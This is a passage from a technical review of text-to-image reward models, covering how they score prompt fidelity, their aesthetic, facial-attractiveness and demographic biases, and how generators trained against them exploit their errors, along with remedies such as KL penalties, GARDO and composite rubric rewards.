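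$$r(x_w,z) - r(x_l,z) = \big[g(x_w) - g(x_l)\big] + \big[h(x_w,z) - h(x_l,z)\big]$$

so a model can lower it through either bracket. A CrossPair has one image $x$, a true prompt $z_w$ and a false prompt $z_l$. The difference is then

$$r(x,z_w) - r(x,z_l) = h(x,z_w) - h(x,z_l)$$

because $g(x)$ appears in both terms and cancels. Adding any function of the image to the reward leaves this loss and its gradient unchanged. The model can lower the loss only by scoring the true prompt above the false one.

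The cancellation also means that CrossPairs give no training signal for correcting $g$, so the beautiful picture of three dogs would still win unless training widened the gap in $h$ from 0.9 to more than 1.3. A model can also take a shortcut by scoring the more natural-sounding caption higher. Winoground guards against this because each of its captions is true of one image and false of the other, so a scorer that used only the text would get exactly half right.

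Su and colleagues made 37,444 CrossPairs from existing datasets without collecting new labels. They wrote the false prompts by swapping attributes between objects, reversing relations such as left and right, or changing a count by one. They mixed the CrossPairs with 119,765 ordinary pairs from ImageReward's data, so CrossPairs made up about 24% of the total.

| Qwen3-2B | Human preferences | Winoground | What'sUp | CV-Count | CountBench | Average of all eight |
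|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 55.3 | 75.9 | 91.2 | 60.4 | 82.8 | 85.4 |
| Preference pairs only | 66.3 | 66.8 | 73.2 | 59.0 | 82.9 | 78.4 |
| Preference pairs and CrossPairs | 66.3 | 71.6 | 92.2 | 71.7 | 90.2 | 85.3 |

CrossPairs restored the average without lowering preference accuracy, and raised counting well above the original model's level. But it recovered only about half of the loss on Winoground, and accuracy on CVBench's relations fell from 78.9% with preference pairs alone to 74.5%.

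These tests have the same format as the added training data, so a test with the prompt fixed is more convincing. In MJ-Bench, people judged which of two generated images better matched a prompt. CrossPairs raised agreement with their judgments from 62.4% to 68.0% overall, and from 66.1% to 75.0% on counting.

The new reward model also improved generators' results on GenEval, where it beat other reward models by an average of 4.0% in best-of-n and 5.5% in reinforcement learning. When it picked the best of 50 images from SD-Turbo, 64.5% of its picks were correct, compared with 62.4% for HPSv3, the next best reward model. With FLUX.1-Schnell, 78.1% were correct, compared with 75.7% for CLIP, the runner-up. With only four candidates, its lead was within sampling noise. Leaving out the CrossPairs made the model only marginally worse at picking images, so they can't account for much of its lead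 in best-of-n.

They mattered far more in reinforcement learning. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 61.5% on GenEval after 50 iterations with the full reward model. With the version trained on preference pairs alone, its accuracy fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50. This may be because training can keep moving towards images with a high $g$, while a picker can choose only from what the generator already makes. GenEval is an automatic scorer, though, and people didn't check these gains.

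In one of Su and colleagues' examples, the prompt asked for a 2D vector logo with a "white background", but a generator trained on the preference reward HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait on a black one. Kao and colleagues also show an HPSv3-optimised image that earns a high reward while breaking the prompt's constraints. Both examples were hand-picked, so we can't tell from them how common such failures are.

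An earlier method uses the same cancellation in the reward itself. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, score each image under two versions of the prompt, one with a wanted quality such as "realistic" and one with an unwanted quality. For a CLIP-style model with image vector $v$ and text vectors $t_1$ and $t_2$, the reward is

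$$v \cdot t_1 - v \cdot t_2 = v \cdot (t_1 - t_2)$$

This removes any preference that is equally strong under both prompts, such as the bias toward reddish images that Shen and colleagues attribute to HPSv2. After they trained FLUX.1-dev this way, raters rated 38.9% of its images excellent for realism, up from 8.2%. Its GenEval score fell from 0.678 to 0.665, so the method improved style but not fidelity to the prompt.

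### The disagreement about counting

PickScore and ImageReward usually beat CLIP, as they do on TIA2's labelled counting images, but on CountBench CLIP scores 82.6%, ahead of PickScore at 73.8% and ImageReward at 63.4%.

CLIP's 82.6% is less impressive than it sounds, because the scorer has to reject only one wrong number. *CountCLIP* (2024) gave the small ViT-B/32 version of CLIP all nine numbers from two to ten, and the model chose the right one for only 27.5% of the images. The two results are compatible, since a scorer that independently beat each of eight wrong numbers 82.6% of the time would beat all eight only about 22% of the time. This doesn't explain why CLIP scores higher than the others.

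The version of CLIP may partly explain these results. Su and colleagues don't say which one they used, but its 57.1% on human preferences matches the figure Ma and colleagues reported for CLIP-H, the large version that PickScore started from. If it is CLIP-H, then PickScore's lower result on CountBench looks like another case of preference training eroding a skill. ImageReward started from BLIP, so its low score may come from its base model instead.

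The images matter too. According to *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, CountBench has 540 images from the web dataset LAION-400M, with captions based on the text that came with them. As the number of objects rises, more of the images are simple flat collections instead of real scenes. This material suits a model like CLIP, which was trained on web images and their captions. On CV-Count, which uses other images, CLIP's lead over PickScore shrinks to five points, and neither model scores far above chance.

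I would put the most weight on which side of the pair stays fixed.

 

CountBench holds the image fixed and changes the number in the caption, so $g$ cancels. TIA2 holds the prompt fixed and changes the image, so any difference in $g$ affects the ranking. If CLIP's $g$ varies for reasons unrelated to counting, CLIP will often rank the wrong image higher, even when it can tell whether "three" or "four" fits each image. PickScore's $g$ may even help it on TIA2, because an image with half-merged wolves is both ugly and likely to show the wrong number of wolves. Scoring TIA2's images against both the right number and a wrong one, with a single version of CLIP, would test this explanation.

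Results with a fixed prompt are more relevant to choosing among generated images, but they vary by generator. In Su and colleagues' best-of-50 test on GenEval, PickScore did better than CLIP with SD-Turbo (60.0% against 57.3%) but worse with FLUX.1-Schnell (71.6% against 75.7%).

### More detail than the prompt asks for

Ba and colleagues kept the prompt and the generator fixed and made the image richer. They had a language model add details of style and texture to 800 short prompts, generated images from both versions with six generators, and compared the average scores of the two sets of images. The table shows the scores for four of the generators, first for the short prompts' images and then for the richer prompts' images.

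| Generator | CLIP | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.336 → 0.309 | 0.188 → −0.078 | 20.69 → 20.40 | 5.88 → 6.17 |
| SDXL | 0.367 → 0.338 | 0.719 → 0.687 | 21.85 → 21.79 | 6.45 → 6.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | 0.340 → 0.326 | 0.955 → 0.914 | 22.03 → 22.01 | 6.56 → 6.78 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.333 → 0.326 | 0.982 → 0.967 | 22.02 → 21.90 | 6.64 → 6.85 |

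CLIP, BLIP, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore all gave the richer images lower average scores on all six generators, while the aesthetic predictor, which doesn't use the prompt, gave them higher ones. We would expect this pattern if the first five models penalise detail that the prompt doesn't mention, as Ba and colleagues argue.

They also assume that people prefer the richer images, but they didn't ask anyone to compare these pairs. Some of the richer images may also have followed the short prompt less well, particularly those from a weak generator such as Stable Diffusion 1.5. The preference models' scores mostly fall by tiny amounts. PickScore's drop of 0.12 on FLUX.1-dev corresponds to a predicted preference of only 53% for the plainer image.

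PickScore was 75.4% accurate at ranking Ba and colleagues' added images above the ones users had preferred, which seems to conflict with this result. But the added images came from a much stronger generator than the users' images. When the generator is held fixed, PickScore no longer favors the richer image.

Ba and colleagues also built the assumption that richer images are better into ICT, their score for prompt content, by giving every image made from a richer prompt the highest possible training target. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on ICT raised its GenEval score from 0.69 to 0.71, while training on PickScore lowered it to 0.66. Ten annotators then compared images for 300 prompts, judging both prompt match and visual appeal. The generator trained on ICT beat the original in 56.2% of comparisons, the one trained on HP, their score for appeal, did so in 70.9%, and the one trained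 on the product of the two scores did so in 67.3%. HP is computed from the image alone, so its win rate, the highest of the three, suggests that appeal decided many of the votes.

### When the prompt asks for something unattractive

A pretty image can satisfy most prompts, so those prompts don't test what happens when beauty and fidelity conflict. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, wrote prompts that ask for qualities people usually dislike, such as poor lighting or broken objects. They scored a conventional image and an image that followed the instructions against the same prompt. In one example, HPSv3 gave the conventional image 11.56 and the one that followed the instructions 0.17, so $g$ easily outweighed $h$.

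Some reward models also favor attractive faces when the prompt is held fixed. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) used an editing network to change one of 40 facial attributes at a time in 100 portraits, and scored every result against the prompt "a photo of a face". Of the 40 attributes, "attractive" had the strongest correlation with the scores of PickScore (0.64), MPS (0.49), HPSv2.1 (0.68) and HPSv3 (0.52). ImageReward's correlation was only 0.30, and CLIP showed no such pattern. Edits can introduce flaws, but HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness on unedited photographs (0.35).

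The preference probably comes from the raters. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank faces, half of them real photographs, and told them that every face was generated. Participants tended to rank real faces higher when they found them more attractive, even when they were told to judge only image quality.

Mannering and colleagues tested whether a reward model that has learned this habit could override a prompt. They used ReNO, which raises a reward by adjusting the random noise from which an image starts, without changing the generator's weights. The prompt was "a photo of an unattractive face" and the reward was HPSv2.1. After 20 steps with the generator PixArt-α, the reward had risen but the images had moved away from the prompt, with average attractiveness increasing from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, as estimated by a separate network.

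Some developers now score fidelity to the prompt separately. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds one score for requested content and another for unwanted additions, because its preference reward "does not explicitly monitor the prompt adherence". *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes an alignment reward that ignores beauty, an aesthetic reward, and a portrait reward. The portrait reward deliberately optimises facial attractiveness, although Mannering and colleagues treat a preference for attractive faces as a bias.

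### Perceived race and gender

A prompt such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital" leaves the doctor's race and gender open, so a prompt-fidelity score should not depend on either. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with ReNO on three fast generators. They searched for starting noise that produced people of a particular perceived race and gender from neutral prompts covering 15 occupations, then optimised that noise for 100 steps. The table shows the percentage of images in each starting group that a classifier labelled White afterwards. The control reward depends only on fine detail in the image and uses no training data.

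| Reward | Asian at start | Black at start | Latino at start | White at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 93.2 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| ImageReward | 83.7 | 80.5 | 64.1 | 96.7 |
| CLIP | 40.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 86.6 |
| PickScore | 30.6 | 8.0 | 24.4 | 78.4 |
| Control | 15.0 | 10.4 | 33.3 | 90.3 |

When Abdel Magid and colleagues maximised HPSv2 or ImageReward, most non-White subjects became White, a far higher share than in the control. When they minimised these rewards instead, only 21% to 24% of Black subjects became White, so the direction of optimisation matters. Maximising ImageReward also changed about 39% of women into men, but only about 10% of men into women.

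When prompts asked for full-body photos and specified the person's gender, optimising PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

To look for the cause, Abdel Magid and colleagues scored matched sets of images that differed mainly in the subject's race or gender. HPSv2 and ImageReward generally ranked White subjects highest, even for negative descriptions such as "dishonest", which suggests a difference in $g$, the image-only part of the reward. VQAScore ranked White subjects highest for positive descriptions but much lower for negative ones. That bias depends on the prompt, so it belongs to $h$ and would remain if $g$ were cancelled. For occupations, the scores tended to favour the gender that holds most of the jobs.

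When a reward is used in training, a modest but consistent difference in scores can become a large change in the images. If several kinds of image satisfy the prompt equally well, $h$ doesn't distinguish between them, so optimisation favours the kind with the highest $g$. The audit changed only the starting noise and didn't train a generator, but Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1. Afterwards, the faces it generated were noticeably younger and more often female.

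The exact percentages are less certain than the direction. Abdel Magid and colleagues classified race by using CLIP to compare each image with portraits of people who had reported their own race. CLIP is also one of the rewards and the basis of two others. The matched images sometimes also differed in earrings, facial hair or background.

Results on generated faces may also fail to carry over to photographs. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened the skin in individual images while leaving the rest unchanged. Picking the best of four versions with HPSv2 favoured darker skin on generated faces but slightly favoured lighter skin on real photographs. This doesn't contradict the audit, because skin lightness is only one part of perceived race, but it does make an audit of generated faces a poor guide to how a scorer would filter photographs. Results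 on generated faces are more relevant to reinforcement learning, where the reward model scores the generator's own images.

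## What happens when a generator is optimised against the score

A scorer can be accurate on nearly all of a generator's usual output and still fail as a training target, because optimisation pushes the generator towards the highest-scoring images, including those the scorer overrates most.

Write the proxy reward of an image as its true quality plus an error:

$$\tilde r(x) = r^*(x) + e(x)$$

Selecting for a high $\tilde r$ favours both good images and images with a large positive error. The harm depends on how the errors are distributed. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, on average half of any gain in the score is a gain in quality, however strong the selection. If most errors are small but a few are enormous, the highest scores belong mainly to overrated images, and stronger selection eventually makes the results worse. *Reward Hacking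 in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect large errors. Strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were scarce in the scorer's training data, where the score is a poor guide to quality.

### From best-of-n to backpropagation

Best-of-n is the mildest form of optimisation because it leaves the generator unchanged. It can make any kind of image at most n times as common as before. If one image in 10,000 has a certain flaw, best-of-256 picks a flawed image at most 2.6% of the time, even if the scorer always ranks flawed images first.

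Reward-weighted fine-tuning teaches the generator to imitate its own high-scoring images, as Lee and colleagues did. In their version, Kim and colleagues generated 100 images for each prompt $z$, kept the ten with the highest scores, and maximised

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,z)\log p_\theta(x|z) + \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(x|z)}{p_0(x|z)}\right]$$

over those ten, where $p_0$ is the original generator and $p_\theta$ the one in training. The second term is meant to keep the two close. Since $p_0$ never changes, however, the term has the same effect as adding $\beta$ to every image's weight. All the training images come from the original generator, so a flaw that is absent from them has little chance to spread.

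Policy-gradient training removes this limit by scoring new images as the generator changes. Black, Janner and colleagues (2024), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation), which treats each denoising step as a decision, much as Fan and colleagues' method does. They found it more effective than reward-weighted training. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) brings this kind of training to newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, which normally follow a fixed path from noise to image. It adds randomness to the path so that training has alternatives to compare. For each prompt it generates a group of images and gives image $i$, with reward $R_i$, the advantage

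$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes the steps that led to images with a positive advantage more likely, and the others less likely. It compares only images made from the same prompt, which suits preference reward models. But dividing by the standard deviation can magnify noise. Four images that score 0.900, 0.901, 0.902 and 0.903 get the same advantages as four that score 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9.

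A policy gradient learns just one number from each finished image. Backpropagation through the reward learns much more, provided that the scorer is differentiable:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial r}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}$$

The gradient of the score with respect to the image shows how to change each pixel to raise the score, and the chain rule carries that gradient back to the generator's weights. Xu and colleagues introduced ReFL, which trains a generator this way, along with ImageReward. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) introduced another such method, DRaFT, and a variant, DRaFT-K, that saves memory by backpropagating through only the last K denoising steps. According to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), DRaFT reached higher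 CLIP and aesthetic scores faster than reinforcement learning did. This efficiency may also lead a generator to exploit the scorer's errors sooner.

### What a KL penalty changes

With the usual KL penalty, training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the generator's divergence from the original. The best possible generator under this objective has a simple form, which He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use to analyse reward hacking:

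$$p^*(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{\tilde r(x)/\beta}$$

Suppose again that one image in 10,000 has a flaw, and that the flaw adds 1 to an otherwise constant score. With $\beta = 0.1$, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the flaw by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so 69% of images end up with it. With $\beta = 0.2$, only 1.5% do, so a modest change in the penalty can determine whether a rare flaw becomes common.

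In the formula, the penalty depends on how rare an image was under the original generator, so it can also suppress correct images that were rare. If the original generator almost never draws ten objects when asked to, a strong penalty suppresses the correct images as much as the flawed ones.

Without any penalty, a generator maximises its expected score by producing only the highest-scoring image for each prompt. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* reports this kind of collapse and attributes it to deficiencies in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that no reward could prevent it, because it follows from maximising the expected reward. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since the second paper uses "reward hacking" to mean producing a very small set of images. A better scorer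 can fix bad images, but even a perfect one would cause this collapse. Keeping the images varied requires changing the objective.

### Four scorers under increasing pressure

Kim and colleagues optimised Stable Diffusion v2.1 against CLIP, BLIP-2, ImageReward, PickScore and their own TextNorm, which compares an image's score for the prompt with its scores for altered prompts. They began with best-of-n sampling, picking the highest-scoring of 16, 64 or 256 images for each of 90 prompts, 30 from each part of their TIA2 benchmark.

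In the paper's examples, BLIP-2's choices got worse as the number of candidates grew. The agreement test had given some warning of this, because BLIP-2 agreed least with people on TIA2's counting and composition prompts. CLIP picked some less realistic images from the larger sets, and ImageReward often picked images that showed only part of an object.

Annotators then compared the four images that each scorer ranked highest. TextNorm's choices matched the prompts better than every other scorer's, for all three numbers of candidates. They won against ImageReward's and PickScore's choices two to three times as often as they lost, and their image quality was similar or slightly lower.

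Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on 30 of the prompts, using both reward-weighted training and DDPO. Their examples show that training too long on any of the four existing scorers could harm both prompt fidelity and image quality. Some images lacked a requested object or included one the prompt didn't mention, while others had the wrong number of objects or didn't show the requested relation between them.

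These runs used the scorer both to optimise the generator and to choose when to stop, so a poor scorer could do damage in both ways. Kim and colleagues counted how many of each version's images outscored those of the original generator, and kept the earliest version with the highest count. If a score keeps rising while the images deteriorate, this rule stops too late.

Three annotators compared the generator trained on TextNorm with the original generator and with those trained on ImageReward and PickScore, using 60 sets of four images. After reward-weighted training, TextNorm won about twice as often on prompt fidelity, with similar or slightly better image quality. After training with DDPO, its lead on fidelity was larger, but its images looked worse.

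Kim and colleagues suspect that the labels caused this loss of quality. They had tuned TextNorm on TIA2, whose annotators judged mainly whether the image matched the prompt. DDPO optimises harder than reward-weighted training, so it may have lost more of the quality that those labels largely did not measure. Lee and colleagues suspected the same cause when their fine-tuned generator produced oversaturated images.

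The comparison supports TextNorm as the best of these rewards for prompt fidelity, though 60 sets is a small sample. It provides weaker evidence that the other rewards made the generator worse than it was before training. Kim and colleagues report no human comparison between the original generator and those trained on CLIP, BLIP-2, ImageReward or PickScore, so that claim rests on their example images.

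### Writing the number instead of drawing it

Black and colleagues found a clear case of reward hacking in counting. They used the VLM LLaVA in the reward and trained a generator with DDPO on prompts of the form "n animals". The generator learned to write something like the right number on the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image they show has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles.

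The optimised generator labelled its turtles with a misspelled number, and LLaVA treated the label as evidence of the count, so the reward rose while the count stayed wrong. A person would notice the error at once. An agreement test on ordinary images would probably have missed this weakness, because generators seldom add such labels before they are optimised against the reward.

The project's web page reports that training eventually destroyed any meaningful image content on every objective tried, not only counting. One objective rewarded images that were hard to compress, and the generator ended up producing noise. This reward involved no learned scorer that could misjudge an image. It measured compressibility accurately, but being hard to compress is a poor proxy for being a good image.

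An aesthetic predictor had a less destructive effect. It pushed pictures of animals towards minimalist black-and-white line drawings, according to AIhub's *training diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (2023). Other measures of attractiveness can push images in nearly the opposite direction.

### Each reward leaves its own mark

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of training the generator Janus-Pro on different rewards. One run used HPSv2 (called HPS in the paper), another used the object detector Grounding DINO, and a third used ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. A fourth combined HPSv2 with Grounding DINO. Each run was planned to last about 3,000 steps.

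Optimising against HPSv2 produced vivid backgrounds and saturated colours, but often made the requested objects and their positions less accurate. Optimising against the detector or the ORM produced plainer scenes centred on the objects, which matched the prompts better but were less varied and realistic. Combining HPSv2 with the detector made training steadier, but the images were still oversaturated.

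The automatic scores followed the same pattern. Training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 and aesthetic scores and lowered the composition scores, until the run collapsed shortly after step 1,200. Training on the detector or ORM raised the scores for matching objects and lowered those for appearance. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, which Hong and colleagues tracked but did not train on, showed no consistent improvement under any of the rewards.

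All four rewards also led to malformed objects, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether scorers could detect such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 image pairs, each with one sound and one malformed image for the same prompt. A scorer got one point for ranking the sound image higher and half a point for a tie. MANIQA and DeQA are image-quality scorers.

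| Scorer | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Scorers with similar accuracy can fail in different ways. HPSv2 is close to guessing. The detector is right in 78% of the pairs where its scores differ, but it gives both images the same score in 71% of all pairs, so training on it gives the generator little signal either for or against malformed objects. MANIQA and the aesthetic predictor rank the malformed image higher more often than not, so training on them could encourage these faults.

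ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own remedy. It asks an existing VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether the image contains unrealistic faults, and uses the normalised probability of "no" as the score:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

The VLM's weights stay the same. A language model repeatedly rewrites the question based on the VLM's mistakes on about 200 labelled images, and the procedure keeps the versions that best separate faulty images from sound ones. Hong and colleagues give an example of a final question, which mentions odd lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. They don't say whether the 202 test pairs were separate from the images used for tuning, so the reported 0.80 may be too high.

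The table shows how adding ArtifactReward to each training reward changed results on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o grades the images. The overall score weights consistency with the prompt at 70%, realism at 20% and beauty at 10%. Arrows go from the result without ArtifactReward to the result with it, for versions of Janus-Pro with one and seven billion parameters. T2I-R1 is an earlier training recipe that combines HPSv2, the detector, ORM and another VLM.

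| Training reward | 1B, overall | 7B, overall | 7B, realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.278 | 0.469 | 0.547 |
| HPSv2 | 0.359 → 0.380 | 0.451 → 0.488 | 0.475 → 0.661 |
| Detector | 0.329 → 0.382 | 0.469 → 0.494 | 0.517 → 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.370 → 0.396 | 0.485 → 0.512 | 0.580 → 0.636 |
| HPSv2 and detector | 0.379 → 0.401 | 0.516 → 0.523 | 0.570 → 0.647 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.392 → 0.404 | 0.516 → 0.535 | 0.593 → 0.645 |

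ArtifactReward raised the overall score in every row, mostly by making the images more realistic. GPT-4o usually rated the resulting images as less beautiful, as we would expect if ArtifactReward discourages exaggerated colour. On a second benchmark, which uses fine-tuned language models as judges, it raised the total score in all five settings for the smaller generator, but by less.

Every reward in the table improved the smaller generator overall, even without ArtifactReward, so the malformed objects from reward hacking came with real gains, at least according to GPT-4o. Only HPSv2 left the larger generator worse overall than before training. A flawed reward can do more damage to a better generator, which may explain why the same rewards helped the smaller one much more.

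### Paying for the KL penalty

Like ArtifactReward, Su and colleagues' CrossPairs tries to improve the reward itself. A KL penalty instead leaves the flawed reward unchanged and limits how far the generator can be optimised for it.

In *Flow-GRPO*, the KL penalty seems to reduce the reward very little. With GenEval as the reward, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.95 on GenEval with or without the penalty, but the penalty kept its average DeQA score at 4.01 rather than 2.77 and its PickScore at 22.37 rather than 21.16. With text-rendering accuracy as the reward, the penalty lowered accuracy only from 0.93 to 0.92. With PickScore as the reward, the penalty's main benefit was keeping the images varied.

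He et al. found that the penalty lowered scores much more. After 2,000 steps of training on GenEval, the same generator scored 0.94 without a penalty and 0.81 with one. After 600 steps on text rendering, the scores were 0.92 and 0.86. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the penalty slows training more than it limits the final result, so it lowers scores more when training stops early.

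Other reports fit this explanation fairly well. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) omits the penalty from most runs because it slows training, but keeps a small one for GenEval, where results were worse without it. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained on GenEval 2, CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 together, and found that a moderate penalty reduced early reward hacking on the secondary rewards and improved the final GenEval 2 score.

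The penalty's drawback is clearest on tasks that the original generator can hardly do. He et al. trained on prompts for one to nine objects and tested on prompts for ten. The original generator was right 1% of the time. Training without a penalty raised this to 28%, while training with the strongest penalty raised it to only 9%.

### Penalising only suspicious images

GARDO tries to avoid this cost by applying the KL penalty to only about 10% of the images. To choose them, it compares the reward with two other scorers, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. Let $w$ be the share of other images in the batch that an image beats on a given score. The measure of suspicion is

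$$U(x) = w(\tilde r(x)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[w(\hat r_1(x)) + w(\hat r_2(x))\right]$$

where $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$ are the two extra scorers. An image that beats 95% of the batch on GenEval but an average of only 20% on the other two gets 0.75, which would probably put it among the penalised images.

GARDO also replaces the reference generator with the current one from time to time, so the penalty doesn't keep pulling training back toward the original generator. This speeds up learning, but the penalty no longer limits how far training can move from the original in total. Finally, GARDO gives more weight to good images that differ from the others in their group.

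The table shows He and colleagues' results after 2,000 steps on GenEval. Both GRPO runs omit the division by the standard deviation, an omission that by itself reduced reward hacking slightly. Diversity measures how much the images for a prompt differ from one another.

| Training | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
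| GRPO, no KL | 0.94 | 22.06 | 0.79 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GRPO, with KL | 0.81 | 22.5 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learns as fast as training without a penalty and avoids most of the damage. On prompts for ten objects, it reached 38%. But it doesn't prevent reward hacking entirely, since PickScore and HPSv3 both ended slightly below their starting values, while the ordinary penalty raised them. ImageReward rose, but GARDO also uses it to help select which images to penalise, so it is not an independent check.

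### Balancing several rewards

Another approach is to train on several rewards in the hope that each will limit how far the generator can exploit the others. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP alone to show how rewards can conflict. After 400 steps, CLIP rose by 7.3% and ICT, the group's own measure of prompt content, rose by 6.2%, but HPS fell by 2.8% and HP, their measure of appeal, fell by 4.4%.

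One argument against using a weighted sum of rewards to prevent reward hacking is that the highest reward a good image can reach varies between prompts. Training on the sum pushes equally hard on every prompt, even where the generator can raise the score only by exploiting a scorer's errors.

PG-OT sets a separate target for each prompt. It generates 50 images in advance and finds the Pareto frontier, the images for which no other image scores higher on one reward and at least as high on the rest. Training then moves the scores of weaker images towards the frontier, using optimal transport to match images to targets with the least total movement. GPT-4o checks the images at intervals and removes any reward that seems to be causing a collapse. The two rewards that remained, ICT and HP, were developed by the same group as PG-OT.

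Ba and colleagues measure success by the share of images that score higher than the original generator's on every reward. For PG-OT, that share was 48.0% on ICT and HP, compared with 36.2% for training on HP alone, the best alternative. On four rewards, it was only 17.1% for PG-OT and 13.7% for HP alone. None of the four weighted sums did better than HP alone on either measure.

Ten annotators also compared images for 300 prompts, considering both prompt fidelity and visual appeal. They preferred PG-OT to one of the weighted sums 79.6% of the time, to the original generator 76.3%, and to the generator trained on HP just 61.3%. As in the group's earlier study, the generator trained on HP did well, which suggests that appeal influenced many of the votes. The study is good evidence that PG-OT makes images people like, but weaker evidence that it improves fidelity.

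### Five million votes and a list of exploits

Ban, Hsu and colleagues built the most elaborate of these rewards in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. Most of the team works at Arena, a site where people see images from two unnamed generators and vote for the one they prefer. They trained a preference reward model on about 5 million of these votes and combined it with checks by a VLM.

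One check covers the requested content, using an average of 18 questions per prompt, ordered as in the Davidsonian method. Another covers unwanted additions, but only for the about 31% of prompts that seem to require strict adherence, because someone who asks for "cat in red moccasins" may welcome a background.

The last checks test for known exploits. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of a generator trained on the first three rewards. The generator repeatedly added unrequested garbled text and drifted towards photorealism when the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration.

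They didn't want to reward the generator for passing these checks, since it might then learn to exploit them too. A detected exploit instead cancels any positive preference reward. If $z$ is the normalised preference reward and $v$ is 1 when a check finds an exploit and 0 otherwise, the reward becomes

$$\bar z = z - v \max(z, 0)$$

If a check finds an exploit in an image, a preference reward of 1.5 drops to 0, while a reward of −0.8 stays the same. The check adds no reward for images without exploits.

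The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the trained generator's image over one from the original, FLUX.2-dev, on 1,000 prompts. The columns show results for generators trained with either the new Arena model or PickScore as the preference reward. The 95% intervals are about ±2.5 points.

| Reward | With the Arena model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Requested content only | 36.6% | 36.6% |
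| Preference and requested content | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| Also unwanted additions | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Also known exploits | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Average of the last two generators | 66.0% | 62.6% |

Neither kind of reward worked well alone. Training only on a preference reward did little for overall quality, and prompt fidelity, as judged by Gemini, fell below the original model's and kept falling. Training only on a reward for requested content did even worse, because it washed out detail and lost the requested style and scenery. Combining rewards doesn't guarantee success either, since an existing recipe based mainly on PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore won only 29.0% of comparisons.

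The exploit checks changed which images won but didn't raise the win rate. Averaging the weights of the generators trained with and without the checks gave the best result. The win rate depended on how the checks entered the reward. When Ban and colleagues rewarded the generator for passing them, the win rate with the Arena model fell from 63.5% to 52.6%.

Training the preference model on more votes also helped, though with diminishing returns. The win rate rose from 53.7% with 10,000 votes to 60.7% with 100,000, and to 64.2% with the full set, which was more than fifty times larger still.

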